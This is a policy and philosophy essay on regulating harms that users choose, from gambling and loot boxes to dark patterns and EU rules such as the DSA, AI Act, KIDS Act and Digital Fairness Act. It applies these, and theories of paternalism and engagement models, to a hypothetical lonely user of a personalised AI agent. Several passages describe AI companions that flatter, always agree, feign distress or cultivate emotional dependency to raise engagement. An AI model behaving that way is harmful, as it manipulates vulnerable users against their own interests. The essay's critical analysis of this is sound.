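# Regulating harms that users choose: gambling, loot boxes, dark patterns, children's design codes, recommender opt-outs and personalised AI agents

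## What is a harm that people choose, and which laws deal with it?

Consensual harm is a loss of welfare that results from something a person chose without being forced or deceived. Gambling is the oldest legal example. A man who loses his rent money at roulette knew that the wheel favoured the casino, wanted to play anyway, and quite possibly enjoyed it. Governments have still regulated casinos for centuries. More recently they have written similar rules for video games, app interfaces, social media feeds and services that children use. They are now starting to regulate AI companions, which are AI systems that people use for sustained emotional or social interaction, whether or not the maker sold them for that.

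Personalised AI agents are the hardest product to fit into this tradition. They are AI systems that remember a user, adapt to them, and converse or act on their behalf. Unlike a slot machine, which offers every player the same game, an agent learns what one person likes and supplies more of it, which for many users is the whole attraction.

### Harm to others, fraud and coercion

With consensual harm, the person who makes the choice is also the one harmed, usually later. Economists call this later harm an internality when the person didn't take it into account in choosing. Most law about harm deals instead with harm to others. We don't need a theory of choice to justify stopping a factory from poisoning a river, because the people injured never agreed to it. Real cases mix the two kinds of harm. A compulsive gambler's children also go without, and a legislator can more easily justify restricting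 gambling by pointing to them.

Fraud and coercion differ from consensual harm because they give a court a defect in the victim's consent. A fraud victim agreed to something other than what she got, as when a player bets on a roulette wheel she doesn't know the casino has rigged. A coercion victim knows what she is agreeing to, but agrees because someone has threatened her with something worse.

The boundaries between chosen harms and threats or fraud are unclear, and chatbots blur them further. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, describes a companion bot that acts upset when a child leaves, or that presents itself as irreplaceable. This is a kind of pressure, but it is hard to call it a threat. Flattery is just as hard to classify. A system that tells a user her business plan is excellent may well be wrong, but fraud generally requires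 a false statement of fact, and praise is opinion.

### A lonely user and an agent she likes

Ruth, an invented example, is an adult who lives alone and has few people to talk to. Her AI agent remembers what she told it last week, takes her side when she describes a quarrel with her sister, and keeps her company every evening. It also orders her groceries and picks out the kind of clothes and gadgets she tends to like, and she rates it five out of five.

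Suppose the provider is honest as well. It has told Ruth plainly that she is talking to a machine, it takes no secret commission from the shops, and she can cancel with one tap. After a year she sees her sister less, spends more than she means to, and rarely hears anyone disagree with her. She would still recommend the agent to a friend. (The case simply assumes that she is worse off. Whether real systems do this to people is a question of evidence.)

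Ordinary consumer law can do little for Ruth. Disclosure works when a customer lacks a fact that would change her mind, but Ruth already knows that her agent is software and that it nearly always agrees with her, and she can check her spending in her bank account. A notice on the screen would help her about as little as a sign over a roulette table saying that the house wins in the long run. She may not know other facts, such as how people like her fare after a year of nightly use. If the provider has that information, a duty to publish it might do some good.

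Ruth's consent is a bigger obstacle, because it is real. She accepted the terms, pays every month and would sign again tomorrow. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that people do enjoy engaging services, but that their enjoyment is poor evidence that they want companies to continue testing how to keep them online for longer than they intended. That seems right, but a regulator would still need some way to find out what Ruth wants other than asking her or watching what she does.

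Ruth is also happy with the agent and does not complain. Consumer authorities learn about much bad conduct from complaints, a civil court needs a claimant, and competition corrects a bad product only if unhappy customers leave. Ruth gave the agent five stars, so anyone who judges it by its ratings will count her as a success. If the provider tunes the next version on those ratings, hers will push it further in the same direction.

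### Five kinds of precedent

Legislators have written rules for products like this anyway, and five families of them bear on Ruth's agent.

Governments regulate gambling by licensing operators and restricting how they may take bets, for instance by capping stakes or enforcing self-exclusion. Self-exclusion is a person's binding request that operators refuse their business for a set period. Loot boxes are video game purchases whose contents depend on chance. Some governments apply gambling law to them, and others require publishers to disclose the odds. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban loot boxes for minors, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026).

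Dark-pattern bans cover interface designs that deceive, pressure or obstruct users so that they act against their own preferences. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of a false claim that a product has almost sold out. Age-appropriate design codes, such as the UK's Children's Code, apply to services that children are likely to use and require protective default settings, which apply unless the user changes them.

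The non-profiled recommender option is the narrowest of the five. It comes from Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces. Recommender systems are the software that selects what a user sees. Very large platforms and search engines that use them must offer at least one version of each that does not rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to infer or predict a person's traits, interests or behaviour.

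These rules treat consent differently. A regulator who enforces a dark-pattern ban can claim to be carrying out the user's wishes, because the interface obstructed what the user wanted. A stake limit stops a gambler from betting more even when he wants to. Ruth's case is closer to the stake limit, so a rule that helps her can be justified only if the law may sometimes override an adult's choice.

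### The four EU instruments in December 2026

The European Union is legislating on nearly all of these subjects at once. Two of the relevant instruments are law and two are proposals.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs online platforms and search engines. Since 2024, platforms open to minors have had to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them, according to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026). The largest services, which the European Commission (the EU's executive) supervises, must also assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, including risks to users' mental well-being. The Commission has begun to use the Act against design as well as content. In early 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and recommender system breached the DSA. The threshold for the top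 tier is 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 31 August 2026). With that announcement, the Commission added OpenAI's ChatGPT to the tier as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties.

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It became law in 2024, and legislators amended it in 2026. Most of its rules have applied since 2 August 2026, and the last of those on high-risk systems will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities. Those two bans took effect in February 2025, but they may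 not help Ruth. Her provider has arguably done neither thing, and, as Roeingh points out, the drafters did not have people who form relationships with chatbots in mind.

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act ("Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy") on 17 September 2026. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* describes its aim as protecting minors from risky digital services and AI systems. It needs the support of the European Parliament and the member states to become law (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). Most of the press coverage concerned its age limits for social media accounts, but the proposal also covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Their providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

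The children's design duties may apply to Ruth even though she is an adult. According to Galissaire, they apply by default unless the provider has established that the user is over 18 through age assurance, which means any method of checking or estimating a user's age. On that reading, a provider that never checked Ruth's age would have to give her the children's version.

The proposal for the Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November 2026. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law on how businesses may treat consumers, with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The regulation would keep the directive's substance and add a chapter of nearly twenty obligations on digital fairness. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover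 for some cross-border infringements. The Act does not bind Ruth's provider today. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, had yet to take positions when the proposal appeared, and the rules would start to apply twelve months after the Act entered into force.

The draft Digital Fairness Act is still the most interesting of the four for Ruth, since it protects consumers of any age from any kind of trader. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), the first commentary by consumer-law scholars, notes that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a "transactional decision". An authority could then object to a practice that took up a consumer's evenings, even if she bought nothing. The draft also lets vulnerability arise from a person's circumstances, not only from a category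 such as age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal lists loneliness among the circumstances that change how people respond to commercial pressure. But the draft requires a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", and ordinary loneliness like Ruth's might well not qualify. Sibony and colleagues leave open how well the proposal would protect consumers where AI agents are involved.

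### Four questions for every precedent

Whether a rule from any of these families would do Ruth any good depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Does an AI agent have the feature the rule attaches to?
2. Can a regulator observe that feature when every user sees something different?
3. Can the provider remove it without removing what the user values?
4. Did the rule work where governments tried it?

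Legislators attach rules to specific features because a statute has to define what it covers. Those features include the stake in a bet, or the price and random contents of a loot box. The Digital Fairness Act's article on addictive design names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. Ruth's agent has no feed and plays no videos, and she comes back because it is pleasant to talk to, so whether the article covers it would depend almost entirely on how broadly a court read the last item. Classifying whole services raises the same problem. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that most people know ChatGPT as a chat interface, which does not necessarily search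 the web. They think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. That question is unsettled, and it is relevant to agents like Ruth's, which are mostly chat.

A personalised agent is harder to inspect than a slot machine. An inspector can test a slot machine in an afternoon because it runs the same game for everyone. The inspector would learn much less from a fresh copy of Ruth's agent, which is a different product without her year of conversations. In Roeingh's example, a companion remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them, promises always to be there, and suggests coming back to talk whenever the child feels misunderstood. No single message looks harmful, so a regulator who samples individual answers would find nothing wrong. Over weeks or months, however, the messages together may teach the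 child to rely on the system at the expense of other people.

One way to see more is through the DSA, which gives vetted researchers a right to request data from the largest services. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect that right to extend to ChatGPT. Another approach is to put the burden of proof on the company. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said the KIDS Act is "reversing the burden of proof", as quoted in LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. With either approach, someone may read or analyse very private conversations, and Ruth might mind that more than anything her agent does.

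Agents differ most from casinos in how hard it is to remove a harmful feature. A casino can lower the maximum stake and still offer roulette. But Ruth's agent needs its memory to know which groceries to order, and that memory is also a large part of what makes it feel like company. The KIDS Act would by default stop chatbots from reusing a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Roeingh illustrates the need for this exception with a child who disclosed suicidal thoughts the evening before to a system that has forgotten them by morning. An agreeable manner is even harder to remove. Comforting a lonely teenager is what makes a companion useful, and Roeingh adds that warm, agreeable behaviour can result from how developers train language models, which the proposal does not expressly address. In that case, the provider may have no separate component to switch off.

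Legislators in a hurry are most likely to skip checking whether similar measures have worked before. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in US states and complains that many copy measures that were ineffective on social media, such as age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that prefers parental controls and industry standards, and one can dispute the verdict on each measure. But Domínguez de Olazábal, who wants stricter rules, has a similar worry, based on what happened with cookie consent. In that account, companies made a sound legal protection hard to use, and the public's irritation then became an argument against privacy law itself. The Digital Fairness Act's main remedy for addictive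 features is an off switch, and Domínguez de Olazábal expects the same cycle if companies hide it in confusing settings.

Evidence that a law has reduced harm needs as much scrutiny as evidence that it hasn't. If betting falls at licensed casinos after a government caps stakes, some players may have stopped gambling and others may have moved to unlicensed sites. Researchers cannot distinguish the two from the licensed operators' figures alone.

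## When may the law override an adult's choice?

Even if researchers proved that a year of evenings with her agent had left Ruth worse off, a legislator would still need a reason to override her wishes. Philosophers have argued about such reasons since the nineteenth century, mostly with drink, gambling, drugs and seat belts in mind. Their arguments apply fairly well to Ruth, except on the question of how she came to want what she wants.

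### Mill and the man who sells himself

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good "is not a sufficient warrant", though others may warn him, argue with him or beg him to stop. Mill left children out of this rule. He also allowed the state to punish a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to support his family, but for breaking that duty, not for the extravagance. Ruth has broken no duty of that sort by seeing less of her sister, though her sister may resent it.

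Mill's defence is partly practical. He argues that even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than an official can, and that when the public interferes in private conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". The philosopher Gerald Dworkin pointed out in *Paternalism* (1971) that this argument is too weak for Mill's conclusion. It supports only a presumption against interference, which officials could sometimes rebut. But Mill also believed that choosing for oneself has value however the choice turns out, and Dworkin thinks this is why Mill made the ban absolute.

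Mill did allow some interference. A policeman may seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky and the man knows it, the policeman must let him cross.

Mill's other exception applies even when a person fully understands the choice. He argued that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void because the principle of freedom does not entitle anyone to be "free not to be free". We normally leave people alone because a voluntary choice is evidence that they find what they chose desirable, or at least bearable. But a person who sells himself into slavery gives up all later choices, so his staying is not evidence that he still wants to be there.

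Mill's exception for people who sell themselves into slavery doesn't cover Ruth, because she renews her subscription every month and can cancel with one tap. It might matter if her provider tied her to a ten-year contract, since Mill thought people should be free to withdraw from almost any engagement that isn't about money. Otherwise, if Ruth is informed, calm and contented, he would let the state warn her but not interfere further.

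### Is the choice really hers?

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to work out which choices deserve this protection. He defended soft paternalism, which lets officials stop a dangerous choice only if it is not voluntary enough, or for as long as they need to find out whether it is. He rejected hard paternalism, which would override voluntary choices too.

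Feinberg described a perfectly voluntary choice as one made by a competent person who is not affected by coercion, subtle manipulation, ignorance or temporary distortions such as rage, exhaustion or drink. He thought hardly anyone ever makes such a choice, so he let the required standard rise with the seriousness of the possible harm and whether it could be undone. Nobody needs to stop a man who spreads cherry jam on his toast thinking it is strawberry, but if he is pouring arsenic on his eggs, someone should stop him and check that he knows what it is.

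In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, which reprints an essay of 1971, Feinberg imagines a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient wrongly believes the drug is safe, the state may back the doctor's refusal, because the patient is not choosing the harm. If he says he wants to harm himself, officials may suspect mental illness and look for other evidence of it. The troublesome patient is the one who says that the pleasure is worth the risk. Feinberg would let him have the drug, unless the danger is so extreme as to cast doubt on his sanity or other people's interests are directly at stake. Likewise, he would have the state confront smokers with the medical facts and perhaps tax cigarettes, but not ban them. (Mill was stricter about taxes. He regarded a tax meant only to make drink harder to get as a partial prohibition.)

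Ruth resembles the patient who accepts the risk. She is not drunk, enraged or in a hurry, and she could probably repair most of her losses, for instance by ringing her sister. She may not know what the agent is doing to her. Feinberg would let officials overrule a choice based on a factual mistake, even one the person refuses to correct, but only when they are nearly certain of the danger, as they are with arsenic. They cannot predict with that certainty that Ruth will be lonelier after a year of pleasant conversation.

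### Where courts disregard consent

Much of this rests on an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that someone who consents is not wronged. Feinberg builds it into his definition of harm. For him, the criminal law may prevent a harm to others only if it both sets back a person's interests and violates her rights, and valid consent removes the violation. By that definition, Ruth's provider has not harmed her, even if it has made her life worse.

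Courts do not always apply the maxim. As Feinberg noted, the victim's consent is no defence to killing or maiming. Judges will not enforce a slavery contract, and some drugs require a prescription however well informed the buyer is. Dworkin also cites rules that stop defendants who broke a safety statute from arguing that the injured person accepted the risk. According to *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, a law article on how to define hard paternalism, paternalism is the real and often unrecognised reason for such limits in accident law. Dworkin's entry *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions that creditors cannot enforce gambling debts under civil law.

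A soft paternalist can explain some of this. Very few people in their right mind ask someone to maim them, so officials may presume that something is wrong. That explanation doesn't fit the gambler, who usually knew the odds. But the rule about his debt is also much gentler than a ban. He may still play, and pay up if he likes, and the courts merely decline to help the winner collect. A legislator could copy this for Ruth by making long subscriptions unenforceable, while leaving her evenings alone. (Whether her provider could plead her consent if she sued is a separate matter.)

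### Insurance against one's own mistakes

Dworkin defined paternalism as interference with a person's liberty solely for that person's own good. Under his later definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will make her better off or promote her interests or values. By these definitions, a warning label isn't paternalistic, because it doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty or autonomy.

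Almost any rule about Ruth's agent would bind the company, not Ruth. Dworkin calls this "impure" paternalism, and his example is a ban on making cigarettes. He thought this differed from a ban on dumping waste, because smokers could avoid the harm if they chose and the manufacturer can fairly reply that no customer is complaining. Justifying the cigarette ban as simply stopping a manufacturer from hurting others was, in his view, mistaken and in practice hypocritical. He suggested that impure paternalism may need stronger reasons than ordinary paternalism, because the manufacturer loses some liberty and gets nothing in return.

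Dworkin still thought some paternalism was justified. Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and to ignore him if he later begged for release, because he knew what the Sirens' song would do to him. Dworkin argued that rational people who know their own weaknesses would take out a similar "insurance policy" with the state. It would protect them from decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and hard to reverse, from decisions made under extreme pressure, and from dangers they understand only in the abstract.

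He sorts smokers accordingly. A smoker who doesn't know the facts needs information. Coercing one who wants to quit but lacks the willpower would only help him do what he already wants. A smoker who knows the facts but discounts them because the illness is decades away is a harder case. To justify interfering with him, the state must argue that he would change his mind if he weighed the illness correctly. Ruth resembles both the second and third smokers. She spends more than she means to, so a spending cap would help her carry out her own plan. Her drift from her sister is more like the distant illness that the third smoker discounts.

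Dworkin attached two safeguards to this. The authorities must prove the harm and its likelihood, since it is "better ten men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". They must also use the least restrictive measure that works, even if it is expensive. Dworkin had citizens' own conduct in mind, and he contrasted it with new drugs, which manufacturers do have to test. The first safeguard therefore need not conflict with the KIDS Act's reversed burden of proof, although it appears to. His view would allow a duty on Ruth's provider to test its agent, but not a duty on Ruth to justify how she spends her evenings.

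### Conly's case for coercion

In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly argues that the government may coerce competent, informed adults when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. She begins by complaining that Americans are too fat, too deep in debt and save too little. The usual remedies are exhortation and willpower, but she observes that exhortation mostly tells people what they already know. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she calls us "intractably irrational" and says that care and introspection cannot fix this. If so, Feinberg's policy of informing people and then letting them choose will often fail.

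She is a hard paternalist only about how people pursue their aims. *Against autonomy* (2014), a review in a political theory journal, explains that on her view the government would help people reach the goals they have set themselves but would not choose those goals.

What Conly would permit in Ruth's case depends on Ruth's aims. If she wants to stay close to her sister and save for retirement, the agent is a poor means to both, and Conly could support compulsory limits on it. If she mainly wants agreeable company after dinner, the agent is an excellent means, and Conly would have no grounds to interfere. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes judgments that are mistaken by the person's own standards, including those of her ideal self, from judgments that are mistaken only by someone else's. Conly's argument applies only if Ruth is mistaken by her own standards. Economists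 can measure some such mistakes, for instance when people pay to restrict their own later choices, but they may find little to measure in a contented user.

### Nudges and the search for true preferences

Libertarian paternalism tries to avoid coercion. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2003 that planners should arrange choices so that people more easily reach their own goals. Standard examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level and an employer that enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. These "nudges" forbid nothing and hardly change anyone's incentives. Thaler and Sunstein add that the food has to go somewhere, so the cafeteria manager influences what students choose wherever she puts it.

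A nudge for Ruth might be an agent that by default ends her session at ten each evening, or shows her a monthly total of what she has bought. She could turn either off. People commonly object that nudges often go unnoticed, and that many exploit the same lazy habits that caused the trouble. Disclosure may address the first objection. In a study of end-of-life care that the entry cites, a default worked just as well after researchers told people about it.

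The economist Robert Sugden has a more basic objection. Thaler and Sunstein want to help people get what they would choose if they reasoned properly, so a planner must strip the errors out of people's choices. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. If there is no such inner agent, the planner may be inventing a "true" preference rather than recovering one. For example, a student who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front may have made no error, because she may have no preference between them that is independent of where they are placed.

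Beck (2023) replies in *The Econ within or the Econ above* that one can correct preferences without believing in an inner agent. The reply relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how well she reasons. In Ruth's case, a planner would only have to notice that she intends to save money but keeps approving purchases that make saving impossible. This seems to me a good but incomplete answer, because it doesn't settle which attitude should give way. Ruth could restore consistency by spending less or by giving up on saving, and a planner who picks one for her faces Sugden's objection again. Another possible reply is that true preferences exist but vary with the setting. Ruth may really prefer the agent on a weeknight and her sister at Christmas, and a planner would then have to learn which settings matter to her.

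### When the seller has formed the wish

All these views start from Ruth's wishes, which her agent has had a year to influence. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has adjusted it to what she can get, as when someone with no friends nearby stops wanting company. A preference is induced when someone else has caused it. Ruth may have both kinds. She was lonely when she signed up, and since then a system that profits from her use has led her to expect company that never contradicts her.

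This weakens every test of consent. On Mill's view, Ruth's choice is evidence that the agent is good for her, but if the provider cultivated her wish for it, the choice is also evidence of the provider's skill. Feinberg suggests that a voluntary choice usually expresses a person's settled values, and after a year Ruth's fondness for the agent may be among them. He doesn't count choices produced by subtle manipulation as voluntary, but his examples are subliminal messages, post-hypnotic suggestion and teaching people in their sleep, whereas Ruth was awake and read every word. Dworkin justifies a parent's interference partly by the child's later approval, but a provider could win Ruth's later approval just by continuing to please her. Conly, Thaler and Sunstein want to serve people's own goals, but they could end up serving goals that the provider gave Ruth.

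But the origin of a wish is not enough to discredit it. A friend who takes Ruth to the opera until she loves it has also created a wish and then satisfied it, and nobody thinks the law should intervene.

One way to tell the cases apart is to ask how Ruth would react if she knew how the agent was influencing her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a nudge limits someone's autonomy if she would reject its influence once she learned of it, and the nudge would then stop working. Suppose the provider's records show that Ruth stays online longer on nights when the agent criticises her sister. If she would be furious to find this out, her consent was defective, and even a soft paternalist could intervene. But if she would only say that of course the agent has learned what she likes, the test finds no defect, even though the agent may have taught her not to mind.

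Mill considered the seller's motive. He thought gambling must be lawful but was unsure whether a person should be free to keep a gambling house. He found considerable force in the argument that people should choose "as free as possible from the arts of persons who stimulate their inclinations" for profit, but he declined to decide the question. He was firmer about drink, where he called the dealers' interest in promoting drunkenness "a real evil" that justifies restrictions on them that would otherwise infringe liberty. But he opposed reducing the number of pubs merely to reduce temptation. On this reasoning, a legislator could justify forbidding Ruth's provider to train its agent to maximise her hours of use much more easily than he could justify rationing those hours.

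Mill's chapter on free discussion offers a further argument, though he was not writing about private life. He trusted human judgment only because people can correct their errors, and they need to hear objections to do so. He observed that absolute princes, and others used to unlimited deference, usually feel complete confidence in nearly all their opinions. An agent that always takes Ruth's side puts her in a similar position. Even if she is sober, calm and knows the facts, she could have lost the ordinary means of finding out that she is wrong.

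A provider could avoid part of the problem by asking Ruth, when she signs up, how much time and money she wants to spend, and offering to hold her to those limits even if she later changes her mind. If she accepts, no one is overriding her choice. But without that agreement, it is not obvious why what she wanted last year, when she was lonelier and had never used the service, should take priority over what she wants today.

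Legislators can justify prevention more easily than withdrawal. Taking away Ruth's agent frustrates a wish she already has, while stopping the provider from cultivating the same wish in its next customer frustrates nothing that customer wants yet. But prevention still deprives some customers who would have been glad of the agent, and legislators will never hear from them.

### The case for leaving her alone

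Legislators would have to make rules for millions of people they have never met. Mill warned that such rules rest on general presumptions that may be false, and that officials may misapply them even when they are true. Legislators may also mistake their own distaste for evidence of harm. Many people, for example, find it sad or ridiculous to befriend a machine. Experiments by Fox and Tannenbaum, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that people's objections to a nudge depended on whether the example used to illustrate it matched their politics. If human beings are as irrational as Conly says, so are the people who would draft the rules.

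Ruth is also an adult, and there is something insulting about a government that hears her say she is happy and concludes that she needs help. Feinberg thought that if the state treats adults as children, they will in time become like children, because people who are not allowed to choose lose the ability to do so. The argument about induced wishes makes the insult worse, because it gives officials a reason to discount anything she says in her own defence, and so could justify almost any interference.

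A fair assessment also considers what Ruth would lose without the agent. That depends on whether she would really spend her evenings with her sister or with the television. People with the fewest alternatives stand to lose most from a restriction. A rule that is right for the average user can still take away the only conversation that some people have all day. Mill similarly objected that limiting the number of pubs inconveniences everyone because some people drink too much.

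The objection I find hardest to answer concerns state power. Feinberg argued that a government can stop private vice only if its officials can look into locked rooms, and that this loses too much privacy. To enforce a rule against excessive agreement, someone would have to read what Ruth typed about her sister and decide when the agent ought to have disagreed with her. The same power would let a government decide which political or religious opinions an agent may endorse in private. Mill feared that a general state education would make people exactly alike, and officials who could set the manner and opinions of the agents people confide in every day would have a more intimate influence than a school. The provider already has much of this power, and Ruth never voted for it, but she can leave the provider more easily than the state. Rules about prices, contract length and cancellation largely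 avoid this objection, because an inspector can enforce them without reading her conversations.

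## How can we tell that people choose what they do not want?

Conly would let the law restrict Ruth's agent if it defeats Ruth's own aims, and a soft paternalist might cap her spending on similar grounds. Both first need to know what those aims are. Economists usually judge what people want by what they do. If Ruth talked to the agent when she could have rung her sister, they infer that she preferred the agent. They call this revealed preference, and online platforms rely on it whenever they treat clicks and viewing time as a measure of what users want.

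*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips after a guest has eaten nearly all of it. She may love chips, or she may hope someone will move the bowl out of reach even as she takes another handful. The host can't tell which by watching her eat, though if the bowl held salad he could safely refill it.

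### Two selves and one user

Kleinberg and his co-authors model a person scrolling through a feed as two selves who share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self looks ahead, decides whether to open the app at all, and would like to leave at a sensible time. Only the reflective self's gains and losses count as the user's welfare. The platform wants to make the user happy, but it can observe only how long she stays. Mill worried about sellers who profit from temptation, but in this model even a seller with no interest in profit can harm users.

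A session has two stages. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. Each item gives her an average value of *v* and takes time worth *W* elsewhere, so she gains *v* − *W*. After each item she is still interested with probability *q*, so she wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average.

In the second stage she has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to her. But each item has a probability *p* of hooking the impulsive self, who moves on to the next one before the reflective self can object. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. It adds *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items on average, and each of them costs her *W*. Together, the two stages give:

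- Items consumed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)
- Welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If her expected welfare is negative, she stays away.

Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is three quarters. With no moreish content, she looks at four items on average and gains 8. If the platform raises *p* to one half, she looks at five items and gains 7. At four fifths she looks at eight and gains 4, and at eight ninths she looks at twelve and gains nothing. If *p* rises any further she quits, so the engineers see engagement climb steadily, peak at the setting where she gains nothing, and then collapse.

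The engineers could also have reached eight items by improving the content. If *q* rises to seven eighths and *p* stays at zero, she looks at eight items and gains 16 instead of 4. The average session is equally long in both cases, so the platform can't tell from its length which one it has brought about.

Some moreishness may be worth having, because what hooks people is often enjoyable too. Suppose *v* rises with *p*, from 3 towards 4. Her welfare then peaks at 9, when *p* is one half, so a platform that removed all moreishness would make her slightly worse off. A platform that maximised her time would raise *p* to about 0.92, where she looks at nearly sixteen items and again gains nothing.

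Even when nobody is hooked, engagement can be a poor measure of what users want, because it also rises when content takes longer to give them what they came for. Kleinberg and his co-authors give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. An assistant that spread a simple answer over six messages would raise engagement in the same way. Kleinberg and his co-authors show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

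In the model, Ruth's reflective self decides whether to come back, so her monthly renewal is evidence that she gains something overall, though not that she wants every evening to last as long as it does. But this inference assumes that she correctly predicts how her evenings will go and, because the model leaves out habit, that a year of use hasn't changed her.

### Paying for restraint

If people have conflicting selves, some people should be willing to restrict their own future choices. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in 2020 on about 2,000 American adults, whom they recruited through Facebook advertisements, and they review the experiment in *Digital addiction* (2026). Participants installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

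The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still spent 12 minutes a day less on the apps than the control group, so part of their earlier use had been habit.

The researchers also gave some participants, again at random, a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, starting the next day. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89% did, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they always stopped when they meant to.

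Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and attribute 31% of participants' social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems that habit made worse. The figure was under ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and over a hundred for 13%. The sample was not representative, although reweighting it to match the US population raised the estimate. The researchers also guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and they think the tool alone would have had a smaller effect.

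Even someone with perfect self-control may use a product she wishes did not exist, because everyone around her uses it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this among American college students. They first asked how much money each student would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. Students chose repeatedly between keeping their account and taking a sum of money. They knew that a computer would set the actual offer and that their earlier choices would decide whether they received it. Asking for more than the account was worth to them could not raise the offer, and might lose them a deal they would have liked.

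Users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok on their own and $47 to leave Instagram. The researchers then described a larger study in which all participating students at the same university would leave together. Users would pay an average of $24 for this to happen on TikTok and $6 on Instagram.

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found that fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying among users who wished the platforms gone, given by 76% of those users for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. General hostility to technology does not explain the result, because students who were asked the same questions about map apps placed a large positive value on the apps' existence. But the samples were small, with 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, and many people declined to take part. Those who declined seem to have liked the platforms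 better, since 39% of the Instagram users who declined said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed to take part.

A time limit would not solve these students' problem, because each would be leaving while the others stayed. Ruth is probably not in this position, because her agent is just as pleasant if her neighbours don't have one. She could still end up in a similar trap if her sister and neighbours began spending their evenings with agents too, leaving her fewer people to ring.

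### Asking people directly

A platform could also ask its users what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, did this with users of Twitter, whose algorithm ranked posts by how likely a user was to engage with them. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They showed each user both sets in random order and asked, for every tweet, whether the user wanted to see more like it.

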